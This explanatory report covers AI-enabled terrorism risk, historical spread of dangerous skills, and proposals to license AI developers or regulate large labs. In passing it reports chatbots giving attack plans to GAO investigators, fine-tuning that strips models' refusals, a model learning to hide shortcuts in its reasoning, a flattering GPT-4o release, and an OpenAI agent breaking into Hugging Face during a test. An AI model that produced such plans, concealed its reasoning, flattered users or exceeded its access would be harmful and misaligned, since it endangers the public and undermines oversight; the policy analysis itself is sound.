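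A test by the US Government Accountability Office has the same problem. The office reported in November 2026 that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators asked for them. This is a serious failure of the models' safeguards, but it would be evidence of uplift only if the plans were better than what the investigators could have produced without AI.

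### How might a first major attack happen?

In *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues (2026), of Harvard's Belfer Center, tried to work out what would go wrong before a major AI-enabled attack. They count an attack as major if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, and they expect it to involve hacking, biology or chemistry. They made nine predictions specific enough to be proven wrong, and studied how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to an attack. Casper explained their reasoning in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026).

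Casper predicts the attacker will probably use an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards. He thinks there is a credible risk of this within months, or a year or two. He is more confident about hacking than about biological and chemical attacks, where there is less public research and there has been no major incident yet.

The evidence on uplift suggests that attackers' skill will depend on their method. A biological attack still seems more likely to come from people with some scientific training than from complete beginners. A hacking attack could come from almost anyone with a capable enough model, though choosing a target where an attack would cause $1 billion of damage may take some expertise.

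Casper worries mostly about precautions that developers fail to take. The developer of a closed model can leave dangerous biology papers out of the training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests even when users disguise them, and monitor conversations and users. He thinks it is not particularly hard to make a closed model very secure by combining all of these measures. A leading company that left its model poorly protected would therefore be lacking caution more than competence.

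Good protection is still expensive. Casper says the best training against disguised requests usually takes over a million hours of chip time, which would cost about $3 million if chips rent for $3 an hour. That is a small expense for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model, but most downstream developers could not afford it. Filtering out dangerous biology can also make a model less useful to legitimate researchers.

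Developers of open-weight models have fewer safeguards to choose from, and attackers can undo them by fine-tuning. Casper estimates that removing a model's refusals or strengthening its harmful abilities this way costs between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars. Attackers may not need to do this themselves, because Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing such models, already hosts about 15,000 versions with their refusals removed.

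## What do earlier technologies show about the spread of skill over decades?

Chatbots have been in wide use only since late 2022, too short a time to show how a dangerous skill spreads over decades. Nuclear weapons, biological weapons, encryption software and computer programming have much longer histories. These technologies spread at very different speeds, partly because different things were scarce in each case.

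### Three physicists design a bomb

In March 1963, when four countries had tested nuclear weapons, President John F. Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. A year later, the Livermore laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, began the Nth Country Experiment to find out how hard it would be for another country to design one. It asked two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates to design a bomb using only public sources.

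According to the National Security Archive (2025), which published newly declassified records of the experiment, the laboratory let the physicists get help with computing but made them communicate with the committee overseeing them only in writing, so that nobody's expression would give them a hint. By April 1967, after about three person-years of work, they had a finished design. A Livermore weapons designer told them that it would have exploded with a force of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb. The bomb would have been too big for a missile but would have fitted in an aircraft or a truck.

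The historian Alex Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, reads the report as an official admission that there were essentially no secrets left in designing such weapons. But James Frank, who edited the report, doubted that just any three physicists would have succeeded, since these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They also had a large advantage over the scientists of the Second World War because they knew from the start that a bomb was possible. OpenAI's publicity about GPT-3 later helped other developers in a similar way.

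Designing the bomb was also cheap compared with producing the material for it. By the experiment's estimates, the reactor and fuel-processing plants a country would need to make plutonium would cost about $60 million, or roughly $600 million in today's money, plus $10 million a year to run. That is comparable to the cost of developing a leading AI system. Access to plutonium or highly enriched uranium is still the most significant barrier to building a bomb.

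Ten countries have built nuclear weapons since 1945, and all but South Africa, which dismantled its six around 1990, still have them. The scarcity of bomb materials explains part of this slow spread, but Japan and Germany have long had the industry and expertise to build a bomb and have chosen not to. Alliances, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and international inspections gave many governments reasons to hold back. Scarcity also helped inspectors, because the reactors and enrichment plants that produce the materials are large enough to inspect.

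### How weapons skills get lost

Knowing how a nuclear weapon works is not enough to build one. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued in "Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons" (*American Journal of Sociology*, 1995) that weapons designers depend on tacit knowledge that no document contains. If designers stopped work and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would be "uninvented" in an important though qualified sense. A country that wanted them again would have to rediscover much of what the designers had known instead of copying it.

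Their history of the wartime Los Alamos laboratory supports this. According to their summary in The Independent, the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff, many for engineering tasks the physicists had underestimated. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis lists what a country needs to build a bomb besides uranium or plutonium. Much of the list is people and institutions, such as materials specialists and organisations that can manage a huge construction project.

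The United States once lost a weapons skill and had to recover it. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office reported that the country no longer knew how to make Fogbank, a secret material used in some of its warheads. It had kept few records from the 1980s, and almost everyone who had made the material had retired or left. When engineers tried to reproduce it, their first batches were faulty because modern purification removed an impurity that turned out to be essential. The original workers had never known that the impurity mattered, so they could not have written it down.

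The Nth Country Experiment is consistent with this, because its three physicists never had to build their bomb. They showed that talented people could do the theoretical work from books. Los Alamos and Fogbank show how much work remains after that.

### Why biological weapons programmes disappointed their sponsors

Biological weapons do not require anything as scarce as plutonium. The equipment is small and has many peaceful uses, which is why the journalist Annie Jacobsen argues in Mother Jones' *How the author of a bestselling book on biological war feels about AI* (2026) that the threshold for entry is extremely low. But many well-funded programmes achieved little, which seems to count against her claim.

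Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons at George Mason University, interviewed scientists from the old Soviet and American programmes to find out why. Her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) estimates that the Soviet Union spent $35 billion over about sixty years and the United States $700 million over 27 years. Both made weapons, but fewer and less advanced ones than you would expect from this spending. Iraq and South Africa did worse. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $10 million over six years on biological weapons and failed at every stage.

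Aum also made the nerve gas sarin and released it in the Tokyo subway in March 1995. CTC Sentinel (2026) points out that the attack killed 13 people, a small number for a group that had scientists and large resources and struck a crowded, enclosed place.

The clearest example of a lack of skill delaying production is a Soviet anthrax weapon described in Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. Scientists in Russia designed the weapon and sent samples and extensive written instructions to a factory in Kazakhstan. The factory's staff could not make it until a team of the designers came to work beside them. Even then, adapting the process to local equipment and conditions took another three years. Production took five years in all, and the result differed from the original.

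Civilian experts also took a long time to become weapons experts. In Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she says leading Soviet virologists needed about five years at a new facility, even with experienced weapons scientists training them. The Americans, who started from nothing, thought they needed about two decades. Skill with one microbe was little use with another, so a group that failed with one and switched had to start learning again.

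The way the programmes were organised added to the difficulty. Much of the necessary knowledge was spread across the members of a team, and secrecy restricted the conversations through which they could learn from one another. Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016), discussing the book, recount that secrecy and rigid planning led some Soviet scientists to fake results, while frequent reorganisations held back the Americans. The need for tacit knowledge slowed the Soviet Union but did not stop it from producing hundreds of tons of anthrax bacteria.

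Experts tend to forget how much they know. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley asked a former Soviet weapons scientist whether terrorists could make an anthrax weapon, and at first he said it would be easy. She asked him to go through the process from beginning to end. At each stage he thought of something else the terrorists would have to know, and in the end he admitted it was not so simple. Former American weapons scientists reacted the same way.

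Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's evidence comes mostly from programmes that ended decades ago. The American one closed in 1969 and the Soviet one in the early 1990s, long before the gene-editing tool CRISPR, published in 2012, made altering DNA much easier. Eden asked whether her argument would still hold with such tools. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks it holds even for AI, because beginners cannot recognise errors in a model's instructions, and even perfect instructions do not give them manual skill. The laboratory trial of 153 beginners fits her view so far. But her strongest cases concern weapons that a factory had to produce in bulk, so they are weaker evidence about a contagious disease, which spreads by itself.

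### The bet between Rees and Pinker

Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, bet that one case of "bioterror or bioerror", beginning by the end of 2020, would cause a million casualties within six months. In 2017 Steven Pinker bet $400 against him, with the winnings to go to charity. In their joint article (Rees, 2021, *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker*), Rees argued that biotechnology would give small groups and individuals enormous power, and that no regulation could be enforced worldwide. Pinker answered that few people want senseless destruction, and that only a fraction of them have the skill and discipline to engineer a dangerous microbe.

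Then Covid-19 killed far more than a million people. The bet excluded natural pandemics, so the winner depended on whether the virus had come from an animal or from a laboratory in Wuhan. According to Ridley, Rees and Pinker agreed in 2022 that Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, two of 11 named public health agencies had said that a laboratory origin was more likely than not. None had. The matching forecast question, Metaculus' *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (2020), closed with the answer "No", which makes Pinker the winner.

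The scientific question remains open, as Pinker stressed in a letter to *The Spectator* (Pinker (2024), in *Betting men*). He won the bet, but he had told Ridley that he put the probability of a laboratory leak at 0.6, so he thought he probably deserved to lose. In January 2025 the CIA favoured a laboratory origin, but with low confidence (Fortune (2025)). That June, an expert group advising the World Health Organization reported that it still lacked much of the information it needed to evaluate every hypothesis, and the organisation's director-general said that all of them must remain under consideration (WHO (2025)). Most of the group's members later wrote, in Nature's *COVID's origins*, that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin.

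The bet between Rees and Pinker is poor evidence about the spread of skill, whoever was right. Rees had predicted that by 2020 thousands or even millions of people would be able to cause a biological catastrophe. If the virus leaked from a lab in Wuhan, trained virologists at an established institute had an accident, which shows a failure of competence or caution rather than amateurs gaining new abilities. If the virus came from an animal, Pinker's win also proves little. Even if such a catastrophe had a 5% chance of happening each year, the chance of four years passing without one would be 81%.

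### Encryption that fitted in a book

Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s the US government classed strong encryption software as a munition and required a licence to export it. American companies could easily get permission to sell mass-market products abroad only if the keys were 40 bits or shorter.

A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles that number. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, found such a key in eight days by trying the possibilities on about 120 workstations and a few larger machines. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student in California, found one in three and a half hours with about 250 workstations. The permitted 40-bit products were becoming useless, though no one could have come close to finding a 128-bit key this way.

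By then, anyone could get strong encryption without paying for it. The American programmer Phil Zimmermann had released a free program called PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy") in 1991, and people soon copied it abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. In 1995 MIT Press had published the program's entire source code as a book, because the export rules did not cover printed books. Readers overseas could scan the pages and turn them back into software. When the engineer Phil Karn asked the State Department about a textbook on cryptography, it allowed him to export the book but not a floppy disk containing the same code.

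The rules were also failing to keep encryption from foreigners, who could write their own. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong encryption. American companies complained that they were losing sales, online shopping needed secure payments, and federal judges had begun to treat source code as protected speech. In January 2000 the government allowed companies to export most strong encryption after a single review, and made publishing source code much easier.

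The controls had more effect than this suggests. For most of the decade, foreign users of American web browsers got weak encryption by default, and most people never change a default. Companies that wanted licences and government contracts obeyed the rules, though volunteers could ignore them. The rules also did harm long after they ended. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using old 40-bit encryption and other weakened methods that nobody had removed.

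### From machine code to coding agents

Programming has spread further than any of these technologies, with little attempt to restrict it. Early programmers wrote machine code, the numerical instructions that a particular computer runs, or a slightly more readable version of it. Very few people could do this. The historian Nathan Ensmenger writes in *The Computer Boys Take Over* (2010) that in 1956 one organisation working on American air defence employed about 700 programmers, three-fifths of all those in the United States, which implies a national total of about 1,200. Over the next five years, the organisation trained thousands more, many of whom left for other employers.

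In 1957 IBM released FORTRAN with a compiler, a program that translates something close to mathematical notation into machine code. FORTRAN cut the number of statements a programmer had to write by a factor of about 20. John Backus, who led the project, recalled that a survey of 26 computing centres a year later found that more than half used FORTRAN for most of their problems. People who already had a computer adopted the new tool quickly, but it took much longer for computers to become cheap and for universities to teach programming.

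The US Census Bureau counted about 450,000 information technology workers in 1970 and 4.6 million in 2014, though many of them did not program. The research firm SlashData estimated that the world had 47 million software developers in early 2025. The definitions differ too much for an exact growth rate, but if the world had twice as many programmers as the United States in 1956, the worldwide number has doubled about every five years since.

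Coding agents are making it hard to say who counts as a programmer. GitHub, the largest website for sharing code, reported in late 2025 that it had more than 180 million accounts, 36 million of them opened in the previous year. Many must belong to students or people who never write a program. But someone who describes a website to an agent and publishes the result, as Moltbook's founder did, has produced software without doing what a programmer in 1956 or even 2020 would have called programming.

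### Ding on wide training

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding offers an explanation of why some countries gain much more than others from general-purpose technologies. These technologies, such as electricity and computers, improve many industries but need decades of adaptation. Electric motors, for example, supplied about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories around 1900 and more than half by 1920.

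Ding thinks that economic rivalry between countries depends more on how widely each one trains ordinary engineers to use a technology than on which one invents it or dominates the new industry. Most accounts emphasise invention or dominance. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemistry and much of advanced science, but the United States trained many more mechanical engineers and spread machine tools through its factories. In the 1980s Japan overtook American companies in memory chips and consumer electronics, but the United States still gained more from computers, partly because its universities had produced so many people who could use them in other businesses.

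Ding's theory is about national economies and does not predict who will have the best AI model or who will misuse one. Chinese companies have come within months of the frontier, and a few excellent specialists may be enough to do that. But his argument does apply to defence, because millions of organisations have to find and fix their own security flaws and many have nobody trained to do it. An attacker only has to train himself. Harmful uses of AI could therefore spread faster than protective ones, even if both depend on the same model.

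### Which comparison fits AI?

Each precedent resembles a different part of the problem:

| Part of the problem | Closest precedent | What they share |
|---|---|---|
| Training a leading model | Nuclear weapons | Scarce equipment, high cost and sites large enough to inspect |
| Copying a finished model | Encryption software | Copies cost almost nothing, and nobody can recall them |
| Using AI for laboratory work | Biological weapons | Success depends on practice as well as instructions |
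| Building software and adapting models | Programming | Better tools let less skilled people do the work |

The nuclear comparison supports controls on advanced chips and large data centres, but it weakens over time. A bomb needs about as much plutonium now as it did decades ago, while the compute needed for a given AI capability falls several-fold each year. A compute limit that excludes almost everyone today will therefore exclude far fewer in five years. Stolen model weights, unlike a stolen bomb, can also be copied any number of times.

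Encryption is the best guide to what happens after someone steals a model's weights or the developer publishes them, but in some ways it makes control look harder than it is. A good programmer could write strong encryption from published papers, so restricting American companies could not keep it from the rest of the world. Only a few companies can train a leading AI model, and if they all kept their weights private, nobody else could write a replacement from papers. The encryption program PGP also ran on an ordinary home computer, while the largest open-weight models need dozens of graphics cards or a hosting company. Governments can regulate hosting companies, which gives them some control at least until models with similar abilities can run on a home computer.

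The biological cases are somewhat reassuring about weapons that someone has to make by hand, but not about hacking, where an AI agent can both know what to do and do it. They are also less reassuring about building AI than they first appear. A Soviet factory worker might wait weeks to learn that a batch had failed, and could not copy a colleague's skill, whereas AI developers get quick results from small models and can share much of their know-how as software. Skill at the largest training runs is easier to lose. If the few companies that do them stopped, some of that skill might disappear, as the recipe for Fogbank did, but the published weights would still work.

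Programming is the most hopeful precedent, since millions of people gained a powerful skill and did far more good than harm with it. But a compiler only translates the instructions a programmer gives it. Someone who used FORTRAN in 1957 no longer needed to know machine code, but still had to understand the problem well enough to describe every step of the solution. An AI agent can work out the steps itself, and may choose some that its user did not want. Programmers also had decades to learn from their mistakes while their numbers doubled every five years or so. If strong models continue to reach the public within months of their first release, their users will have much less time to learn.

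## Should AI developers need a professional licence?

Tens of millions of people have taken up programming without first having to pass an examination. Surgeons and the engineers who approve bridges need a licence, which they can lose. Several lawyers, computer scientists and engineers want to license AI developers in the same way. American software engineers have already tried a version of this idea, with little success.

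### How licensing works in medicine and engineering

Texas began licensing engineers in 1937, after an explosion at a school killed nearly 300 students and teachers, according to the Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors. Every American state now has a similar law. John Knight and Nancy Leveson describe the usual requirements in *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* (Communications of the ACM, 2002). A candidate must earn an accredited four-year degree, pass an eight-hour exam on the fundamentals of engineering, work for four years, pass a second exam on professional practice, and get recommendations from licensed engineers.

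Most engineers never get a licence. Nearly all states exempt people who work for a company, and on a construction project only the person who authorises the designs needs a licence. In 2001 about 40% of civil engineers had one, but only 10% of electrical engineers.

Licensed professionals must also follow a code of conduct, and a board can punish those who break it. Penalties for doctors range from a fine or extra training to the loss of the licence. In 1981 a walkway collapsed in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City and killed 114 people. An engineer had verbally approved an unsafe design change, assuming that a colleague would check it. He argued that each engineer was responsible only for his own part of the work. The American Society of Civil Engineers' conduct committee held instead that the engineer whose seal is on the final design is responsible for all of it.

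People who are harmed can also sue for malpractice. In an ordinary negligence case, the jury decides whether the defendant took reasonable care. *AI Malpractice*, by the law professor Bryan Choi (2024), explains that a malpractice jury decides only whether the professional departed from customary care, meaning the profession's accepted practices. Other experts testify about what is customary, and a minority practice can count. The rule protects professionals whose work often ends badly even when they do it well, such as doctors, whom a jury might otherwise blame for every patient who dies.

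Courts have become less willing to let doctors set their own standard of care. In 2024 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence American judges, finished a new summary of medical malpractice law. *Regarded as Competent* explains that the new summary treats customary practice as evidence of proper care rather than as the definition of it. English law also limits how far professionals can set their own standard. Under the Bolam rule, professionals are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of their peers accepts, but the practice must also stand up to logical scrutiny.

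### Sharma's proposal

Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, makes a detailed case for licensing in *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025). In one of her examples, developers built hundreds of AI tools for Covid-19 within months, and some hospitals began using them. A later review of 62 models meant to diagnose the disease or predict its course from chest images found none fit for clinical use. Reviewers found basic errors in how developers had trained and tested such tools. Sharma blames engineers who lack the competence to build better systems, or whose employers tell them not to, which shows a lack of caution. She wants licensing to deal with both problems.

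Anyone who builds commercial AI products would need a licence. Academic researchers and open-source contributors would not, just as a scientist who studies new treatments in a laboratory is not practising medicine. A licensing board would decide which tasks count as AI engineering. Sharma thinks training a model must count, but leaves open whether collecting the data or testing the result should. The board could also create different grades of licence, as medicine does for doctors and nurse practitioners.

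Sharma wants a single federal board because AI products cross state borders easily. Its members would include AI engineers and members of the public, and she suggests equal numbers of practising and non-practising engineers. Universities would have to teach safety, security and ethics, which few AI degrees now require. The profession would write detailed technical standards, and tribunals would punish engineers who ignored them. Medical boards are often short of staff and slow to discipline doctors, so Sharma proposes funding the AI board generously and perhaps giving enforcement to a separate agency, such as the Federal Trade Commission.

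The licence would also give engineers a way to refuse their employers. Suppose a manager tells an engineer to release a model before the safety tests are finished. At present, the company can ignore the engineer's objection or reassign the job. Under Sharma's scheme, the engineer could answer that obeying would be malpractice and might end their career. Any licensed replacement would have the same reason to refuse. Sharma compares this to a hospital, which cannot order a doctor to see twice as many patients if that would put patients in danger.

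In *Setting a Higher Bar* (2023), a shorter version of the argument, Sharma adds that employers would probably pay for their engineers' malpractice insurance, as hospitals do for doctors, which would give employers a financial reason not to give reckless orders. A senior engineer would officially stamp the finished product and, like the engineers held responsible for the Hyatt Regency collapse, answer for everything from the choice of data to the final tests.

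The exemption for open-source work leaves a large gap. Sharma says that if the profession prohibited releasing highly capable models as open source, Meta could not make its engineers release them. But a volunteer who downloaded such a model and removed its refusals would not need a licence, and neither would someone who only used the modified model.

### Malpractice without a licence, and licences for fewer people

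Choi would rely on the courts. He argues that a profession deserves the customary-care rule when its work depends on judgement rather than exact science, bad results are unavoidable, and society cannot do without the service. A licence is neither necessary nor sufficient for the rule to apply. Courts first applied the rule to doctors when medical education was still poor. Some courts now hold architects and engineers to ordinary reasonable care, although both professions are licensed.

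Choi thought in 2024 that AI developers did not yet pass this test, mainly because society could still manage without AI. For the time being he preferred strict liability, which makes developers pay for the harm their systems cause, however careful they were. A 1938 summary of American law took the same view of flying. It classed flying as ultrahazardous because pilots could not control aeroplanes as reliably as drivers controlled cars, crashes did serious harm, and flying was not yet common or essential. Choi expects that as AI becomes essential, courts will move to customary care where experts have to use their judgement, and to ordinary negligence where experts can agree on what to do.

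Sharma thinks courts will refuse to apply customary care to AI engineers unless a formal licensing system exists. She also doubts that lawsuits are enough, since victims may not know that AI harmed them and can struggle to prove how. Choi's approach spares anyone from having to design a licensing exam, but it works after the harm is done, and no developer could pay for a catastrophe.

Ní Fhaoláin, Hines and Nallur (2023), in *Statutory Professions in AI governance and their consequences for explainable AI*, propose licensing far fewer people. The law would require a new kind of professional, called an AI Architect, to sign off certain systems during development and before use. Other programmers would need no licence. The architect's duty to the public would come before the employer's wishes, and an architect dismissed for doing that duty could claim wrongful dismissal.

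Architects would also have to carry insurance. Of the 229 regulated professions the researchers counted in Ireland, 69 required it, and all 69 involve work that affects people's health, safety or rights. The researchers would introduce the scheme through government purchasing, so at first only companies selling AI to the state would need an architect.

The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) takes a position between the two. It wants people who design, develop or oversee AI systems that directly affect public safety to meet the same licensing standards as professional engineers. That would cover people who build the software that runs a power station, but presumably not those who build a program that recommends films. The society represents licensed engineers, so it stands to gain if more work requires their licence.

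### What happened to the software engineering licence

In 1998 Texas became the first state to license software engineers. The next year Don Bagert, who supported licensing, predicted in Communications of the ACM that it would probably spread to most of the United States. In May 1999 the council of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the society of computing professionals that owns the magazine, opposed licensing as premature and unlikely to make software more reliable. In June 2000 it withdrew from a joint committee with the IEEE Computer Society, another professional body, because the committee's work had become too closely tied to licensing.

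Knight and Leveson led an ACM task force that looked at software whose failure could kill people. The task force concluded unanimously that the existing engineering licence would be neither practical nor effective. Candidates would have to study fluid mechanics and thermodynamics, which few programmers need. Almost everyone who wrote such software would also be exempt, because they worked for a company or the government.

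The IEEE's American branch and Computer Society, the NSPE and the Texas board carried on and produced a specialised examination. Twelve people took it when it first ran in April 2013, and six passed. Over the first five sittings, 81 people took it. In April 2017 it had 15 first-time candidates, while the chemical engineering examination had 317, according to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018). NCEES, the council that runs the engineering examinations, discontinued it after April 2019.

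IEEE-USA blamed the low number of candidates for the software engineering licensing examination partly on the general engineering examination, which they had to pass first and for which many competent software engineers were unprepared. An NCEES official gave another reason: it is hard to get people to take an examination if state boards do not regulate the work. Phillip Laplante, who chaired the committee that wrote the software engineering examination, said in Communications of the ACM that 40 states already required licences for certain software work, but he expected only a very small percentage of software professionals to need one.

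This history is clear evidence against a licence that hardly anyone is required to hold. It is weaker evidence against Sharma's plan, which would apply to company employees and make the licence a condition of doing the work. But it suggests that an exemption could easily defeat the plan. If Congress passed it but exempted people who work in industry, as most states do for engineers, nearly everyone who trains a frontier model would be exempt.

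### Laws and bills in 2025 and 2026

No American law or bill from 2025 or 2026 appears to require individual AI developers to hold a professional licence. The phrase "AI professional licensing" has come to refer to restrictions on chatbots. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots* uses it for laws in Tennessee and Idaho that ban chatbots from posing as qualified mental health professionals. A federal bill introduced in March 2026 would ban chatbots from falsely claiming any professional licence, with damages of up to $5,000 per violation. A New York bill would let users sue a chatbot's operator for harmful advice of a kind that only a licensed professional may give.

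These measures protect the licences of doctors and lawyers from AI but do not create a licence for AI developers. States have also passed laws on AI developers. Steptoe (2026), a law firm that tracks these laws, lists acts in Illinois, New York and Virginia whose titles refer to safety measures, transparency and independent verification, not personal licences.

### Is there enough agreed knowledge to examine?

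An exam needs questions with agreed answers. Knight and Leveson found no agreed body of knowledge for safety-critical software in 2002, and AI changes much faster than software did then. They also noted that examiners typically took three years to update a test, and had adopted multiple-choice questions because candidates had challenged subjective marking in court. A multiple-choice exam cannot easily show whether someone would notice that a model's test results looked too good.

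Sharma replies that no profession has complete standards. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing why they work, and accountants had to adapt when cryptocurrency appeared. A licence can still set a minimum and prohibit the worst practices. She is right about the Covid-19 tools and the security flaw at Moltbook, since experts already knew how to avoid that flaw and many of the errors in the tools. However, a minimum standard for frontier models is much harder to write, because their developers are still discovering what can go wrong.

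### Would engineers really stop a company?

Critics of Sharma's proposal say boards and executives decide what a company builds, so licensing its engineers would target the wrong people. Sharma answers that executives depend on engineers to tell them what is feasible and safe, and that a licence would let engineers insist on that advice.

In 2025, OpenAI released a flattering version of GPT-4o despite some testers' doubts. Under either Sharma's scheme or that of Ní Fhaoláin and colleagues, a licensed engineer would have had to approve the launch, and might have refused. But the automatic tests looked good and users liked the update, so an engineer who approved it could have argued convincingly that other competent engineers would have done the same.

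Customary care is also a weak standard when a few companies employ most of the experts. If these companies all tested new models for only a week, a week could become the customary standard. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that developers could use the Bolam rule this way to defend themselves against a charge of recklessness. The requirement of logical scrutiny limits this defence, and so would standards from a board that the companies did not control. A company could also avoid hiring cautious engineers and look for one who was willing to sign, which protection from dismissal would not prevent.

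### Who gains, and who escapes?

Licensing usually benefits people who already have a licence. Doctors have used their control of licensing boards to limit competition, and American cosmetologists need, on average, ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. Sharma acknowledges this danger and suggests antitrust enforcement and a board that practising engineers do not dominate. She also argues that personal licences would help small companies more than licences for firms or models would, because engineers who left a large company would keep their licences and could use them to reassure investors.

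The costs would still fall more heavily on small companies. Knight and Leveson mentioned malpractice premiums of up to $50,000 a year in some professions. At that rate, a start-up with ten licensed engineers would pay $500,000 a year. That sum would be trivial for a company that trains frontier models. Ní Fhaoláin and colleagues' scheme would be cheaper, since a small company might need only one architect.

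Developers abroad would be largely beyond the reach of an American licensing board. It could not discipline engineers at Z.ai or Moonshot, whose open-weight models Americans can download. Even in engineering, where licensing is well established, the Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors has reported a significant rise in complaints about fraudulently sealed work on freelance websites, some of it apparently by unlicensed people in other countries. The computer security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Licensing AI Engineers* (2024), saw the appeal of Sharma's idea but doubted that it was feasible.

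Rules for buyers would avoid part of this problem. A hospital or government department can refuse any system that a licensed architect has not approved, wherever its developers live. This is a good reason to begin with government purchasing, as Ní Fhaoláin and colleagues suggest. Such a rule would have kept many of the useless Covid-19 tools out of public hospitals, but it wouldn't stop a criminal from running a downloaded model at home.

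### Who is responsible when AI writes the code?

AI agents now write much of the code that a licensed engineer would once have written. *Rethinking Software Engineering for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) argues that engineers remain responsible for the result, including security flaws in AI-written code, and recommends recording the agents' decisions. This fits well with a licence to approve systems, because the person who seals a bridge design has not drawn every part of it either.

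*Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) is more sceptical. A licence certifies scarce human judgement, and existing rules do not define what a licence means when the judgement came from a machine. The paper suggests certifying particular ways of working with AI instead of the whole person, or making licence holders strictly liable for any AI output they sign. Strict liability would discourage people from signing work they had not checked. But agents can produce code faster than anyone can read it, so a careful licence holder would have to delay the work or rely on other AI systems to check it. The licence holder might not be able to tell whether those systems had missed something.

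### What could a licence show about safety?

In 2000 the ACM worried that people would take a software engineering licence as an assurance that its holder could produce reliable systems, when the field did not know enough to give that assurance. This worry applies even more to AI, because no test can yet establish how a model will behave in every situation. A hospital manager who saw a licensed engineer's stamp on a model might reasonably believe it was safe, although the engineer could only have confirmed that it passed the available tests.

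A licence could support narrower claims, such as that its holder knows not to test a model on its training data, can check whether common tricks get past the model's refusals, keeps proper records, and understands when to stop a release. A practical exam could go further by asking candidates to find a hidden fault in a model. Examiners would know the answer, so they could mark the exam objectively without multiple-choice questions. But they could only plant faults they already understood, so a good score would not show that a candidate could find a new one.

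The whole profession may also be wrong. Doctors once treated patients by bleeding them, and a rule of customary care would have protected a doctor who did it in the accepted way. AI developers could similarly agree on a safeguard that makes things worse. A standard might require them to penalise any mention of shortcuts in a model's written reasoning, which could teach the model to hide its shortcuts, as Google's accidental penalty did.

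A licence to build AI would have to expire quickly. Most American engineering licences were valid for life when Knight and Leveson studied them, and many states did not require further training. An AI engineer who passed an exam three years ago would have qualified before any company released a reasoning model, but could be responsible for testing one today.

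## Should rules attach to the developer, the model or the use?

Most lawmakers have written rules for companies, models or uses rather than for individual engineers. Developer-based rules apply to a company because of its characteristics, such as earning or spending more than a certain amount. Model-based rules apply to a model because of the compute used to make it or what it can do, whoever made it. Use-based rules apply to what people do with AI, such as choosing whom to hire, whichever model they use.

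Each kind of rule suits a different view of where the danger comes from. Use-based rules make sense if AI is harmless until someone applies it to something sensitive. Model-based rules make sense if some models are dangerous in almost anyone's hands. Developer-based rules make sense if the danger depends mostly on how a company works, including what it tests, how well it guards its models' weights and whether it will delay a release. Developer-based rules come closest to governing by competence, though they assess the organisation rather than the individual engineer.

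Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, shares that last view, writing in 2026 that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that developers can make the risks much worse by blundering, and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But he considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate. If he is right, a law that raised every developer to the level of the best would still not make AI safe.

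### The case for regulating large developers

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that laws on frontier AI should cover large developers rather than particular models or their uses. Ball is a policy analyst who later worked on AI at the White House, and Ramakrishnan is a law professor at Yale.

Use-based rules leave developers free to experiment, but they put the burden of compliance on hospitals, schools and employers, few of which can inspect the models they use. Model-based rules spare those users but require a legal definition of a dangerous model, and the usual measure, training compute, is crude. A company's total spending on AI research is a steadier guide to whether it works at the frontier, because it does not depend on how the company trains its models in a given year.

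Some dangers also arise before a company releases a model. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, the website for sharing models, during an internal test of hacking ability. The agent used a model that OpenAI had not released, so a rule about how OpenAI runs its tests would have applied, but a rule about products or customers would not. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a bill that two members of Congress introduced two days after the disclosure. The bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing, so it might not have covered the breach that prompted it.

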